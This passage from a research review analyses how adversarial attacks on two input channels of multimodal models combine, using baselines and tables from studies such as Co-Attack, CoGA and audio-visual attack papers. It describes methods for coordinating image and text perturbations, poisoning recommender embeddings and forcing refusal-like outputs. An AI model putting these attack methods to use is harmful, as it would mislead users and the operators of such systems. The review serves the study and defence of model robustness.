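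The baselines hold exactly in the two middle cases. With uniform margins, each extra unit of loss breaks the same number of examples, so the error rates add until no correct examples are left. With exponential margins, each extra unit breaks the same share of the examples that are still correct, so the error rates combine as they would if the attacks succeeded independently.

As an attack reduces the margins in equal steps, each step makes some share of the still-correct examples fail. The joint attack beats the independence baseline if that share keeps rising, and falls short of it if the share keeps shrinking. The share rises when margins follow a bell curve. It tends to shrink when a dataset mixes fragile and robust examples, because the fragile ones fail first. Real data could plausibly fit either description, so a histogram of margins would be useful in any study of joint attacks.

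The linear model satisfies Loewe additivity exactly, whatever the margins, so none of these results means that the two attacks reinforce each other inside the model.

### When one channel changes the effect of the other

Real reinforcement requires the change in one channel to alter the effect of the change in the other. To see where this comes from, one can approximate the model's loss L, the quantity an attacker usually tries to increase, to second order:

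L(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂) ≈ L(x₁, x₂) + g₁ᵀδ₁ + g₂ᵀδ₂ + ½δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for each channel, and the H matrices contain second derivatives. Calculating the 2×2 interaction term from losses instead of error rates, with both perturbations fixed, cancels everything except the cross term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂. The joint attack raises the loss by more than the sum of the increases from the two separate attacks if the cross term is positive, and by less if it is negative.

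Multiplication inside a model produces such a term. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes Pythia, a model that answers questions about images and combines image and question features by multiplying them element by element. Suppose each channel supplies the number 1, the score is their product, and the answer is right when the score is positive. An attack that lowers one number to 0.4 lowers the score by 0.6. Adding the losses from two such attacks predicts a score of −0.2 and a wrong answer, but the actual score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the answer stays right. If each attack lowers its number to −0.5 instead, either one alone makes the answer wrong, but both together give a score of 0.25 and a right answer.

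Gating can have the opposite effect. A gate is a number, computed from the inputs, that controls how much weight a model gives to a feature. Suppose the score is 1 + g·v, where the first channel sets the gate g and the second supplies the evidence v. On clean inputs, g is 0.1 and v is 1, so the score is 1.1. Attack A raises the gate to 0.9, which raises the score to 1.9. Attack B changes the evidence to −2, which lowers the score only to 0.8 because the gate is nearly closed. Together, the attacks produce a score of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which gives a wrong answer. The attention layers in current language models can be attacked in a similar way, because they compute the weight of each image patch partly from the text.

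A cross term in the loss can arise without such a mechanism. A common loss for a score s is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises at an increasing rate as the score falls. For an example with a score of 2, the linear model's two attacks raise this loss from 0.13 to 0.22 and 0.24. Adding both increases to the original loss gives 0.33, but the joint loss would be 0.40, even though the damage to the score is additive.

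The approximation is also reliable only for small perturbations. An attacker who optimises both changes together may choose different changes from one who prepares them separately, and comparing the joint attack with the single attacks then no longer isolates the cross term.

### Separate budgets or a shared one

In the linear model, the joint attacker had a full budget for each channel. If the attacker has to divide one budget between the channels, attacking the second channel adds less. Let η₁ and η₂ be the sensitivities of the two channels, meaning how far one unit of perturbation can lower the margin. The table compares the largest loss from a joint attack with the largest loss from attacking only the more sensitive channel.

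| Budget rule | Largest joint loss | Gain if η₁ = η₂ | Gain if η₁ = 3η₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget ε in each channel | ε(η₁ + η₂) | 2.00 times | 1.33 times |
| Shared, squares of the two sizes add up to ε² | ε√(η₁² + η₂²) | 1.41 times | 1.05 times |
| Shared, the two sizes add up to ε | ε·max(η₁, η₂) | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

The second rule is an ℓ2 budget, which limits the combined length of both perturbations. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, use it to prove how much perturbation a model can withstand. Their model adds the scores from the two channels. If M is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, an attack on both channels must have a combined length of at least M/√(η₁² + η₂²) to change the answer. For an attack on the first channel alone, this minimum is M/η₁.

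When one sensitivity is much larger than the other, the two guarantees are almost equal, so attacking the second channel hardly helps the attacker. Both guarantees are lower bounds, however, so the smallest successful attack may be considerably larger.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides one budget between channels with weights that sum to one, which is closer to the third rule. They estimate the damage as a sum of one term per channel, each proportional to that channel's weight. Under that approximation, the best attack puts the whole budget on the most vulnerable channel. Their attack uses a "temperature" setting to vary the division from an even split to almost complete concentration. They report that favouring vulnerable channels makes the attack stronger than treating all channels alike. Because their formula has no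 cross term, it can't detect cases such as the gate, where both changes are needed.

A shared budget also needs a common unit. Zhang and colleagues perturb the model's extracted features and measure each change relative to the size of that channel's features. Vishwamitra and colleagues count how many parts of the input the attacker removes, which works for both pictures and text. In their worst case, the attack always succeeded after removing 1.16% of the input. But removing one word may matter far more than removing one pixel, so this count is a poor way to compare budgets between text and pictures.

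### How one attacked input defeats three

If the reasoning so far is right, informational redundancy should protect a model against an attack on one channel. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, a 2021 conference paper, tested this on three tasks with three inputs each, so that two inputs stayed clean when one was attacked. The first task was to recognise kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound. The second was to detect cars from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from two camera views. The third was to classify film reviews as positive or negative from audio, video and text.

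Standard fusion in the table joins the features of all three inputs before the final layers. The "attacked input left out" rows are for models trained on only the other two inputs. Action and sentiment results are percent accuracy, and car results are average precision, a detection score out of 100.

| Task | Model | No attack | First input attacked | Second input attacked | Third input attacked |
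|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (frames, motion, sound) | Standard fusion | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Robust fusion | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| | Attacked input left out | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Cars (camera, LiDAR, stereo depth) | Standard fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| | Robust fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| | Attacked input left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment (audio, video, text) | Standard fusion | 79.8 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
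| | Robust fusion | 82.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| | Attacked input left out | – | 78.6 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

The clearest case is car detection, where the data are highly redundant because any two inputs are enough for a score above 90. Even so, attacking one input ruined the standard model's performance. Averaging the outputs of three separate models was no more robust, as an attack on the LiDAR map reduced the averaged car score from 93.6 to 3.2.

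Robustness to a missing input is poor evidence of robustness to an attacked one, because a sum doesn't limit how far one channel can move the result. Suppose each of three channels contributes 1 to a score, and a positive total gives the right answer. If a sensor fails and contributes 0, the total is still 2 and the answer is right. If an attacker can push that channel's contribution to −5, the total is −3 and the answer is wrong. A system that adds its channels therefore behaves like an "either" system only while attacks are too weak to outweigh the clean channels.

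The robust fusion method adds a small network that compares the three sets of features and estimates which input, if any, an attacker has altered. The model can fuse all three inputs or leave out any one of them, and it weights these four options by the network's estimates. The attackers in the tests knew about the defence and optimised against it. For cars, the network identified the attacked input at least 93.5% of the time. For kitchen actions, whose inputs share less information, the rate was as low as 73.4%.

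The paper leaves attacks on several inputs at once to future work, so how they interact is unknown. For standard fusion on kitchen actions, a second attack can't lower accuracy, because one attack already reduces it to 0.0%. Robust fusion makes a second attack more useful to an attacker. If two inputs are altered so that they agree on a wrong answer, the clean input may look like the outlier. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), which detects attacks partly by measuring how far the predictions from picture and text agree, acknowledges a similar problem, which is that agreement can be high both for harmless inputs and for coordinated attacks on both channels. A defence that reduces the damage from single attacks may thus turn redundant attacks into synergistic ones, even while it makes the system safer overall.

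The paper justifies its focus on one input by noting that sensors rarely fail at the same time unless they are physically coupled. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but weaker for deliberate attacks, and two of the three inputs in the car task come from cameras.

### Sound and picture attacked together

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) measured all four conditions on models that identify instruments in videos of solo musicians. They used FGSM, a one-step attack that changes every input value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient. FGSM calculates the audio and visual changes from the clean video, so the joint attack combines the same changes used in the two single attacks.

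The table shows accuracy in percent for six of their models. The last column, calculated from the first three, gives the accuracy expected if the attacks were independent. A measured joint accuracy below this value indicates synergy.

| Model | No attack | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 | 18.2 |
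| Concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 | 26.5 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 | 13.6 |
| Concatenation, similar features | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 | 26.7 |
| Concatenation, full defence | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 | 43.5 |
| Concatenation, PCL defence | 83.65 | 81.73 | 37.50 | 36.54 | 36.6 |

Of the first three models, one adds the sound and picture features, another places them side by side, and the third uses one channel's features to rescale the other's (FiLM). All three show synergy by the independence baseline. With only 104 test videos, each video changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, but the gaps from the baseline are substantial. The model that adds the features classified 4 videos correctly under the joint attack, while independence predicts about 19. No model exceeds the additive baseline, though, so the results could in principle be explained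 by different videos falling to different attacks.

The synergy doesn't seem to require interaction during fusion. In the sum and concatenation models, the final layer adds the contributions from sound and picture, so the joint attack changes each class score by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. Any synergy in these models must come from the distribution of margins, as in the bell-curve example. FiLM, the only one of the three models in which one channel rescales the other, shows a slightly smaller gap. Its low joint accuracy fits Tian and Xu's suggestion that more interaction between sound and picture during fusion might weaken a model against joint attacks, but simple addition does just as badly without any multiplicative interaction.

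The last three models show that training can change how the two attacks combine. A model trained to represent sound and picture similarly shows slight redundancy. Tian and Xu's full defence instead pushes the two representations apart and uses stored examples from the training data to clean up attacked features. The result is close to independence. PCL, an existing defence, is also close to independence, but for a different reason. The PCL model relies almost entirely on the picture, so attacking the sound barely matters and the joint attack is hardly better than attacking the picture alone.

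A discrepancy between two of the paper's tables weakens the evidence for the concatenation model. The other table lists its accuracy as 25.00% instead of 45.19% under the picture attack, and 50.00% instead of 51.92% under the sound attack, with the same joint accuracy of 15.38%. If the attacks acted independently, the expected joint accuracy would then be 14.1%, so these figures show no synergy. Tian and Xu don't explain the difference. On Kinetics-Sounds, a larger dataset of human activities, the conclusion for the same type of model also depends on which table one uses.

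Stronger attacks leave so little accuracy that interactions between inputs are hard to measure. PGD, which repeats the gradient step many times, reduced accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 72.42% to 6.22% when it attacked the sound and to 1.90% when it attacked the picture. The joint attack left 0.77%, whereas 0.16% would remain if the two attacks succeeded independently. This is slight redundancy, presumably because the few clips that survive one attack are unusually robust to the other.

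The results also suggest that a clean channel may not make up for an attacked one. A model with only the picture recognised 81.73% of the instruments. The concatenation model recognised 51.92% with the same clean picture and attacked sound, so ignoring the sound would have given better accuracy.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, found both outcomes with the same fusion method on two larger datasets. On AudioSet, whose clips carry labels for 527 kinds of sound event, mean average precision fell from 0.427 to 0.339 when they attacked the video and to 0.310 when they attacked the audio. Attacking both lowered it by 0.245, which is more than the additive baseline of 0.205, the sum of the two separate losses. None of Tian and Xu's models exceeded that baseline. This is weaker evidence than error rates would give, because average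 precision depends on how the model ranks all the clips and needn't fall in proportion to the number of clips it gets wrong.

On Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the video reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 6.6%, while attacking the audio reduced it only to 85.6%. Attacking both reduced it to 5.0%, just 1.6 points lower than attacking the video alone. Li and colleagues stated the same perturbation size for single and joint attacks, but their formulas don't make clear whether the joint attack could use that full amount on each input or had to split it between them.

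### When a model prefers one input

Researchers call heavy reliance on one channel modality preference. Yang and colleagues explain that it can arise because a model that can already classify most training examples from one channel learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. In their account, the model also gives the preferred channel a larger weight, which magnifies any perturbation there. If that channel is also easy to perturb, its sensitivity η far exceeds the other's, and an attacker gains little from attacking a second channel.

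For example, their jointly trained model for Kinetics-Sounds had an accuracy of 64.3% on clean clips, 61.6% under an attack on the picture and 11.0% under an equally large attack on the sound. Removing the sound left an accuracy of 23.0%, so the attacked sound was worse than none. Accuracy was 26.8% when both channels were attacked, higher than when only the sound was. But the joint attack had a budget of 0.5 and the single attacks had a budget of 1.0, so the difference doesn't show that the two attacks interfered with each other.

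In Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, the video decided the result on Kinetics-Sounds. The preferred channel therefore depends on the networks that process each channel as well as on the dataset. The apparent preference also depends on how large a given attack budget is for sound and for pictures. Anyone who chooses the "weak" channel for a threat model based on results from a different system may choose the wrong one.

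To defend the model, Yang and colleagues enlarge the weaker channel's margin and then adjust the weights to maximise the guaranteed radius. This raised accuracy under the sound attack from 11.0% to 32.7% and under the joint attack from 26.8% to 46.8%. Balancing the channels makes the model more robust, but it should also make joint attacks more attractive relative to single-channel ones, because an attacker with a shared ℓ2 budget gains up to 41% from a second channel when the sensitivities are equal and almost nothing when they are very unequal.

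Their theory assumes that each channel contributes separately to the score. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because sound and picture both influence every internal representation. They therefore tested only the first step of their method on a transformer, and it helped little. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under the stronger sound attack and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under the corresponding picture attack.

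More recent studies confirm that channels differ in vulnerability, though they focus mostly on improving training and don't measure interactions. Zhang and colleagues attacked one channel at a time in HighMMT, a model that handles many types of data, and found that robustness differed clearly between channels even when the perturbations were the same size relative to the features. Their training method penalises large gradients, most heavily in the vulnerable channels, and they report that it improved robustness by 11% to 22% on three datasets. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training (training on attacked examples) against attacks on one channel reduced robustness to attacks on others.

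*SynIB* (2026) also addresses preference, but its aim is to make models use information that only the combination of inputs provides. It argues that models settle on shortcuts that use one channel, or information both channels share, before they can learn synergistic cues. Its training method penalises a model for remaining confident when one input is corrupted. This may well improve accuracy on tasks that need both inputs, but it also moves the model towards the "both channels are needed" system, where a successful attack on either channel is enough. Designers of safety-critical systems may instead want models that avoid relying on synergistic information, but *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* found no method in the literature it covers that deliberately does this.

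## Designing perturbations for two inputs together

Tian and Xu prepared their sound and picture attacks separately, and applying both together still did more damage than applying either alone. But some naive combinations do less damage than one of the attacks alone, and researchers have tried to avoid this by designing the two perturbations together.

### Why two successful attacks can cancel

A model that takes images and text turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Many models then merge the two into one combined embedding, which determines the answer. One can picture this embedding as a point that moves in one direction when the image changes and in another when the text changes. If the two movements simply add, with lengths a and b and an angle β between them, the point moves a total distance of

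√(a² + b² + 2ab·cos β)

Suppose the image attack moves the point by 3 units and the text attack moves it by 2.

| Angle between the movements | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If any movement above 1.8 units changes the answer, each attack works alone, but the two fail together when the angle between their movements is 150°. At any angle above about 109°, the combined attack moves the point less than the image attack alone would. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a naive combination should typically move the point further than either attack alone, but not as far as the sum of their separate movements.

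The distance a point moves only roughly predicts whether an attack succeeds, because the model's answer depends on where the point ends up. Suppose a model has two possible answers, separated by a flat boundary. If each movement alone crosses the boundary, their sum crosses it too, whatever the angle between them. Two successful attacks can cancel only if the boundary is more complicated, or if changing one input alters the effect of changing the other (the cross term in the loss). In visual entailment, for example, a model decides whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. One attack alone may change the answer from "supports" to "contradicts", and the other may change it to "neither", but the two together may leave it at "supports".

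CLIP, a widely used model, embeds images and texts separately, with no combined embedding, and treats an image and a text as a match if their embeddings are close. To break a match, an attacker must move the two embeddings apart, so the difference between their movements matters instead of the sum. If the embeddings move by 3 and 2 units, they shift by 5 units relative to each other when they move in opposite directions, but by only 1 unit when they move in the same direction. A large angle between the movements therefore helps an attacker against CLIP.

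### Choosing the image change after the text change

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, illustrate the problem with ALBEF, a model that merges image and text. Changing only the image switched the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction, but the attack failed when they also changed the text without taking the image change into account.

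Their method, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because words are discrete and hard to optimise. It replaces one word so that the combined embedding moves as far as possible while the image is still clean. It then keeps the new text fixed and looks for the image change, within a small pixel budget, that maximises

L(new image + new text, old image + new text) + α·L(new image + new text, old image + old text)

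Here L measures the distance between two combined embeddings. The first term increases as the image change moves the embedding away from where the new text left it. The second increases with the embedding's total distance from its starting point, which prevents the two changes from cancelling out. For example, if the text has moved the embedding by +2 along some line, an image change of −3 makes the first term 3 but leaves the embedding only 1 unit from where it started. Setting α above zero made the attack stronger, and values from 1 to 5 gave similar results. For CLIP, the second term instead increases with the distance between the new image and the new text.

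Zhang and colleagues measured the angles on a visual entailment dataset. When they prepared the changes separately, the angles in the combined embedding ranged from 0° to 180°. With Co-Attack, most were below 90°.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. TCL is another model that merges its inputs. In the retrieval tasks, the model searches for the text that matches an image or the image that matches a text, and the figures are for the top result.

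| Model and task | Image only | Naive combination | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image to text, Flickr30K | 56.20 | 64.00 | 73.80 |
| CLIP, text to image, Flickr30K | 43.68 | 51.08 | 58.14 |
| CLIP, image to text, MSCOCO | 41.44 | 46.34 | 50.98 |
| CLIP, text to image, MSCOCO | 26.70 | 29.75 | 32.31 |
| ALBEF, image to text, Flickr30K | 66.10 | 65.70 | 70.60 |
| ALBEF, text to image, Flickr30K | 63.54 | 62.92 | 67.22 |
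| ALBEF, image to text, MSCOCO | 54.30 | 60.54 | 58.84 |
| ALBEF, text to image, MSCOCO | 46.77 | 51.08 | 51.13 |
| ALBEF, visual entailment | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL, visual entailment | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |

In visual entailment, separately prepared image and text changes clearly interfered with each other. Adding the text change lowered the image attack's success rate by 6 to 7 points. Coordinating the two changes reversed this loss, but the success rate was only 2 to 4 points higher than with the image attack alone, so access to the text helped little. For CLIP on Flickr30K, combining separately prepared changes already beat the image attack by more than 7 points, and coordinating them added another 7 to 10.

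On MSCOCO, Co-Attack did worse than the naive attack against ALBEF's image-to-text search, although the paper states that it beats every baseline. Improving the attack on one input can also help as much as coordinating attacks on both. On Flickr30K, an image-only attack that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image reached 70.20% against ALBEF's image-to-text search, almost the same as Co-Attack's 70.60%. The slight interference for ALBEF on Flickr30K is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 60.00% instead of 66.10% for an image-only attack on the same combined embedding.

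Even the interference in visual entailment depends on what the attacks optimise. The table's figures for this task come from attacks on the model's output scores. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF's combined embedding instead, the text attack succeeded in 33.17% of cases, the image attack in 42.28% and the naive combination in 52.72%. The combination was therefore more successful than either attack alone, but less than the 61.4% expected if the attacks were independent and the model made no errors on clean inputs.

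### A harder goal can turn redundancy into synergy

How well a naive combination appears to work also depends on how the researchers define success. For CLIP on Flickr30K, Zhang and colleagues report how well the attacks kept correct texts out of first place, the top five and the top ten.

| Correct texts kept out of | Text only | Image only | Additive baseline | Naive combination | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
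| First place | 19.6 | 56.2 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| Top five | 10.5 | 49.9 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 79.5 |
| Top ten | 6.3 | 42.2 | 48.5 | 52.9 | 74.9 |

The naive combination falls 12 points short of the additive baseline under the first criterion but exceeds it by 4 points under the last. Co-Attack exceeds the baseline by 26 points under the last criterion. This is probably because a small movement can displace a text from first place, while pushing it out of the top ten takes a large one. The two attacks may achieve that larger movement only together, as in the bell-curve example with decision margins.

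The figures are probably percentage-point drops in the retrieval rate. They can't be the share of all searches that failed, because any search that misses the correct result in the top five also misses it in first place, yet Co-Attack's figure is higher for the top five. The additive baseline can be applied to these drops without knowing the retrieval rate on clean inputs, which the independence baseline would require.

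### Opposite verdicts on naive combination

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether combining separate attacks is worthwhile. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked six models that classify memes as hateful or harmless. They paired each altered image with the altered text from an attacker with the same access, and every model did worse than under either attack alone. In *CoGA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that naively combining attacks doesn't necessarily help, contrary to the expected "1 + 1 > 1".

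| | Meme study | *CoGA* |
|---|---|---|
| Task in the test of naive combination | Hateful or harmless | Questions about an image |
| Attacker's access | The training data, but not the model | The encoders, but not the later stages |
| Fusion | Late, middle and early | Separate encoders, then a fusion stage |
| Success | A correct label flips | The model's decision changes |
| Evidence on naive combination | Error rates for six models | One pictured example |

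The last row resolves much of the disagreement. In *CoGA*'s example, a model correctly counts two giraffes after an image attack, a text attack or a naive combination of the two, but answers "one" after the coordinated attack. This shows that naive combination can fail on a particular question, which doesn't contradict a study in which such combinations raised the average error rate. *CoGA*'s tables don't contradict that study either, because they include no naive combination. Co-Attack's results on visual entailment are much better evidence that combining attacks can backfire.

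The task probably matters too. A meme classifier has only two labels, so only one answer can be wrong. The image attacks with access to the model or its training data targeted the opposite label, and the guided text attacks used the changes that most reduced confidence in the correct one. The image and text changes therefore pushed the same score in the same direction, even though they were prepared separately. Attacks on embeddings, as in *CoGA*, are designed to disrupt the representation without targeting a particular answer, so changes to the two inputs can more easily counteract each other.

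The attackers also had different information. The meme attackers who had the training data trained a similar model and used it to prepare their changes, which carried over to the real target. An attacker who has only the encoders can calculate how each embedding will move, but not how the fusion stage will combine the movements.

The strongest results in the meme study came from attackers who had the training data. Their joint attack fooled ConcatBERT, which places image and text features side by side (middle fusion), on 73% of the memes it had classified correctly. It fooled a version of MMBT, which feeds both inputs into one transformer (early fusion), on 67%. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the type of fusion hardly affects vulnerability in general, but that middle and early fusion may be most vulnerable to joint attacks.

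The paper reports single-channel rates for groups of models, not for these two individually. Image attacks with this access flipped 44% of correct answers on average, and text attacks flipped 16% to 19%. These averages imply a combined rate of about 53% to 55% if the attacks act independently and 60% to 63% if their effects add, so both models appear to show synergy. The comparison is plausible because neither model stood out under single attacks, but it is rough and uses only the two worst results out of six.

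The classifiers were also weak before the attack, with accuracies of 59% to 63% on a binary task. Many of their correct answers must have been close calls or lucky guesses, and an attack that merely made the output random would flip about half of them. The joint attacks did better than that, but similar gains on a more accurate model would be more convincing. The image budget was 0.1, roughly 13 times Co-Attack's budget of about 0.008 if both studies scale pixels from 0 to 1.

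### Guiding each change by the other input

*CoGA* reverses Co-Attack's order. It first moves the image embedding away from the original image and text. It then generates several altered texts and picks one that is far from the altered image but still close to the original wording. Wu and colleagues found that attacking the image first worked best for their method, so Co-Attack's order may not be the best choice for other methods.

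The table compares *CoGA* with its strongest text-only baseline and with PGD on the image. Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. All figures are attack success rates in percent, and the two baselines are calculated from the single attacks.

| Model and task | Text only | Image only | Independence | Additive | Co-Attack | *CoGA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
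| ALBEF, visual entailment | 13.34 | 15.59 | 26.9 | 28.9 | 22.56 | 36.51 |
| TCL, visual entailment | 14.74 | 9.04 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 21.82 | 26.47 |
| ALBEF, visual grounding | 10.42 | 11.70 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 15.06 | 26.26 |
| BLIP, visual questions | 21.04 | 15.89 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 14.24 | 44.10 |
| ALBEF, visual questions | 60.26 | 41.30 | 76.7 | 101.6 | 46.50 | 66.86 |

*CoGA* exceeds even the additive baseline in the first four rows. In the last row, it adds less than 7 points to a text attack that already succeeds on 60% of questions. Co-Attack does worse than attacking the text alone on both question-answering models, so two changes designed to work together can still interfere with each other on a new task.

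However, the single attacks in this table differ from *CoGA*'s own image and text steps. The image step uses the original text as a guide, which an attacker who changes only the image could also do. The text step chooses among several candidates and may replace more than one word. Some of the apparent synergy may therefore come from stronger individual steps rather than from combining them. Separating these explanations would require running each step of *CoGA* alone.

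### When the gradients serve different users

The two changes can also conflict when each is aimed at a different group of users. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studied shopping recommenders that use a product's picture and description. The attacker changes the embeddings of both to get an unpopular product into as many users' top 50 recommendations as possible.

The attacker sums the gradients of all the targeted users, once to choose the change to the picture and once to choose the change to the description. Some users' recommendations respond mostly to pictures and others mostly to descriptions, so different users dominate the two sums. The attack then moves the picture towards one group's taste and the description towards another's. Xian and colleagues call this cross-modal gradient mismatch.

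The conflict arises because a product must pass a threshold to enter a user's list. Suppose it needs 1.5 more points to enter either Anna's list or Ben's. The new picture adds 1 point for Anna only, and the new description adds 1 point for Ben only, so the product enters neither list. A description that added just 0.7 points for Anna instead would have put it on her list.

Xian and colleagues ranked users by their contribution to each gradient and compared the top groups. The average Jaccard similarity, the number of users in both groups divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.262 to 0.575 across six combinations of model and dataset. If the groups are equal in size, about 42% to 73% of each group also belongs to the other. The groups therefore differ only partly, although Xian and colleagues describe them as largely distinct.

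Their remedy rewards the attack for making the two gradients point in similar directions, but this coordination recovered very little. For the model VBPR on baby products, the stronger attack raised the average share of users who saw the product from 0.667% to 4.111% without coordination and to 4.143% with it. Across all 12 tests on undefended recommenders, coordination increased the attack's gain by at most 3.5%.

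Coordination sometimes made a much larger difference in adversarial training. After VBPR had trained on uncoordinated attacks, the coordinated attack still increased the exposure of clothing products by 898%, compared with 28% after training on coordinated attacks. For MMGCN, another recommender, the increases for baby products were 9.3% and 8.6%. The coordinated attack is hardly stronger than the uncoordinated one, so the large benefit for VBPR may not come from training against a stronger attack. Xian and colleagues report no attacks on pictures or descriptions alone, so their results can't show whether attacking both together is synergistic.

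### When "synergy" means that both parts helped

Researchers often support claims of synergy with an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see whether the results get worse. This shows only that each part helps. *CoGA* has one setting for how strongly the text guides the image attack and another for how strongly the image guides the choice of text. Its success rate on visual entailment was 30.41% with both at zero, 32.11% with only the first at its maximum, 35.61% with only the second at its maximum, and 36.83% with both at their maximums. Wu and colleagues call this "a clear synergistic effect", but the interaction is slightly negative, because the combined gain is 0.48 points less than the sum of the separate gains.

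*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) calls its attack "Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy". The attack learns one textured image perturbation and one text perturbation, which are meant to work on any input and make the model answer "I am sorry". The score is the similarity between the model's answer and this phrase, with a maximum of 1. Because this is a similarity rather than a success rate, the additive baseline applies but the independence baseline doesn't. The table covers LLaVA on generated images.

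| Task | No attack | Image only | Text only | Additive baseline | Both, optimised separately | Both, optimised jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.310 | 0.756 | 0.624 | 1.070 | 0.796 | 0.835 |
| Captioning | 0.420 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 1.073 | 0.823 | 0.896 |
| General questions | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.710 | 0.854 |
| Specific questions | 0.495 | 0.829 | 0.816 | 1.150 | 0.841 | 0.903 |
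| Average | 0.424 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.950 | 0.793 | 0.872 |

Joint optimisation improved every score, by 0.079 on average, but the average score is still below the additive baseline. In three of the four tasks, that baseline is above the maximum possible score. Only the results on the general questions suggest synergy. On those questions, the image attack alone scored below the clean input, while the joint attack scored far above the additive baseline.

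Even this case depends on a weak single-input attack. An existing image-only method scored 0.804 on the same general questions. Using that score raises the additive baseline from 0.509 to 0.875, slightly above the joint attack's 0.854.

Fang and colleagues' paper calls for caution for two other reasons. In all 12 comparisons on LLaVA, covering three datasets and four tasks, the full attack scores exactly 0.050 above one competing method and 0.080 above the other. These gaps would normally vary more between separate measurements, and the paper doesn't explain why they don't. Fang and colleagues also say that a term in their objective aligns the image and text gradients, but as written, the attack minimises the size of the gradients' product, which rewards small or perpendicular gradients instead of aligned ones.

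Some attacks on two inputs involve little coordination. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) learn an image perturbation and a set of trigger words that work across many inputs. They optimise the image perturbation against the original texts and choose the words using the original images. The result is a naive combination by the definition used here, even though each part is designed using the other modality.

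### Naive combinations as a lower bound

An attacker who can coordinate two changes can also combine them without coordination, so the success rate of a naive combination is a lower bound on what the best coordinated attacker can achieve with the same goal, knowledge and budgets. Redundancy measured with a naive combination may disappear when the changes are designed together. It nearly did for CLIP's top result, where the shortfall from the additive baseline shrank from 12 points to 2. Results for Co-Attack and *CoGA* are also lower bounds, because neither method searches all pairs of changes. Counting every example that any of the available attacks breaks, as described earlier, gives a tighter bound.

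The bound applies to the damage but not to the synergy, because better optimisation can also strengthen the single attacks and so raise the baseline. Fang and colleagues' general questions show how much this can matter.

Some attackers can't coordinate the two perturbations, though. If the person who uploads an altered image doesn't know what text will accompany it, results from a naive combination may reflect the real risk better than results from Co-Attack.

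## When the inputs agree, conflict or complete each other

Besides altering pixels, which usually means nothing to a person, attackers can use manipulations that carry meaning, such as a spoken sentence, on-screen text or a caption. The combined effect of two such manipulations depends partly on their content. They may support the same false answer, support different false answers, or each supply part of a message that misleads only when the parts are combined.

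### The same false answer in sound and picture

Chen and Ghadiyaram also attacked the sound and picture of the same videos together, on the object-naming benchmark MMA-Bench. In their aligned condition, a synthetic voice and a line of on-screen text named the same wrong object, picked at random. Neither was tailored to the other, so this is a naive combination whose two parts share a target.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer, in percent. The baselines are calculated from the single attacks and the clean rate, which is below 0.5% in every row.

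| Model and question type | Speech | On-screen text | Independence | Additive | Both, same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, visual | 24.27 | 50.34 | 62.4 | 74.6 | 83.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 34.93 | 46.17 | 64.8 | 80.6 | 83.43 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview, visual | 2.43 | 5.80 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 9.27 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview, audio | 6.23 | 10.23 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 19.85 |
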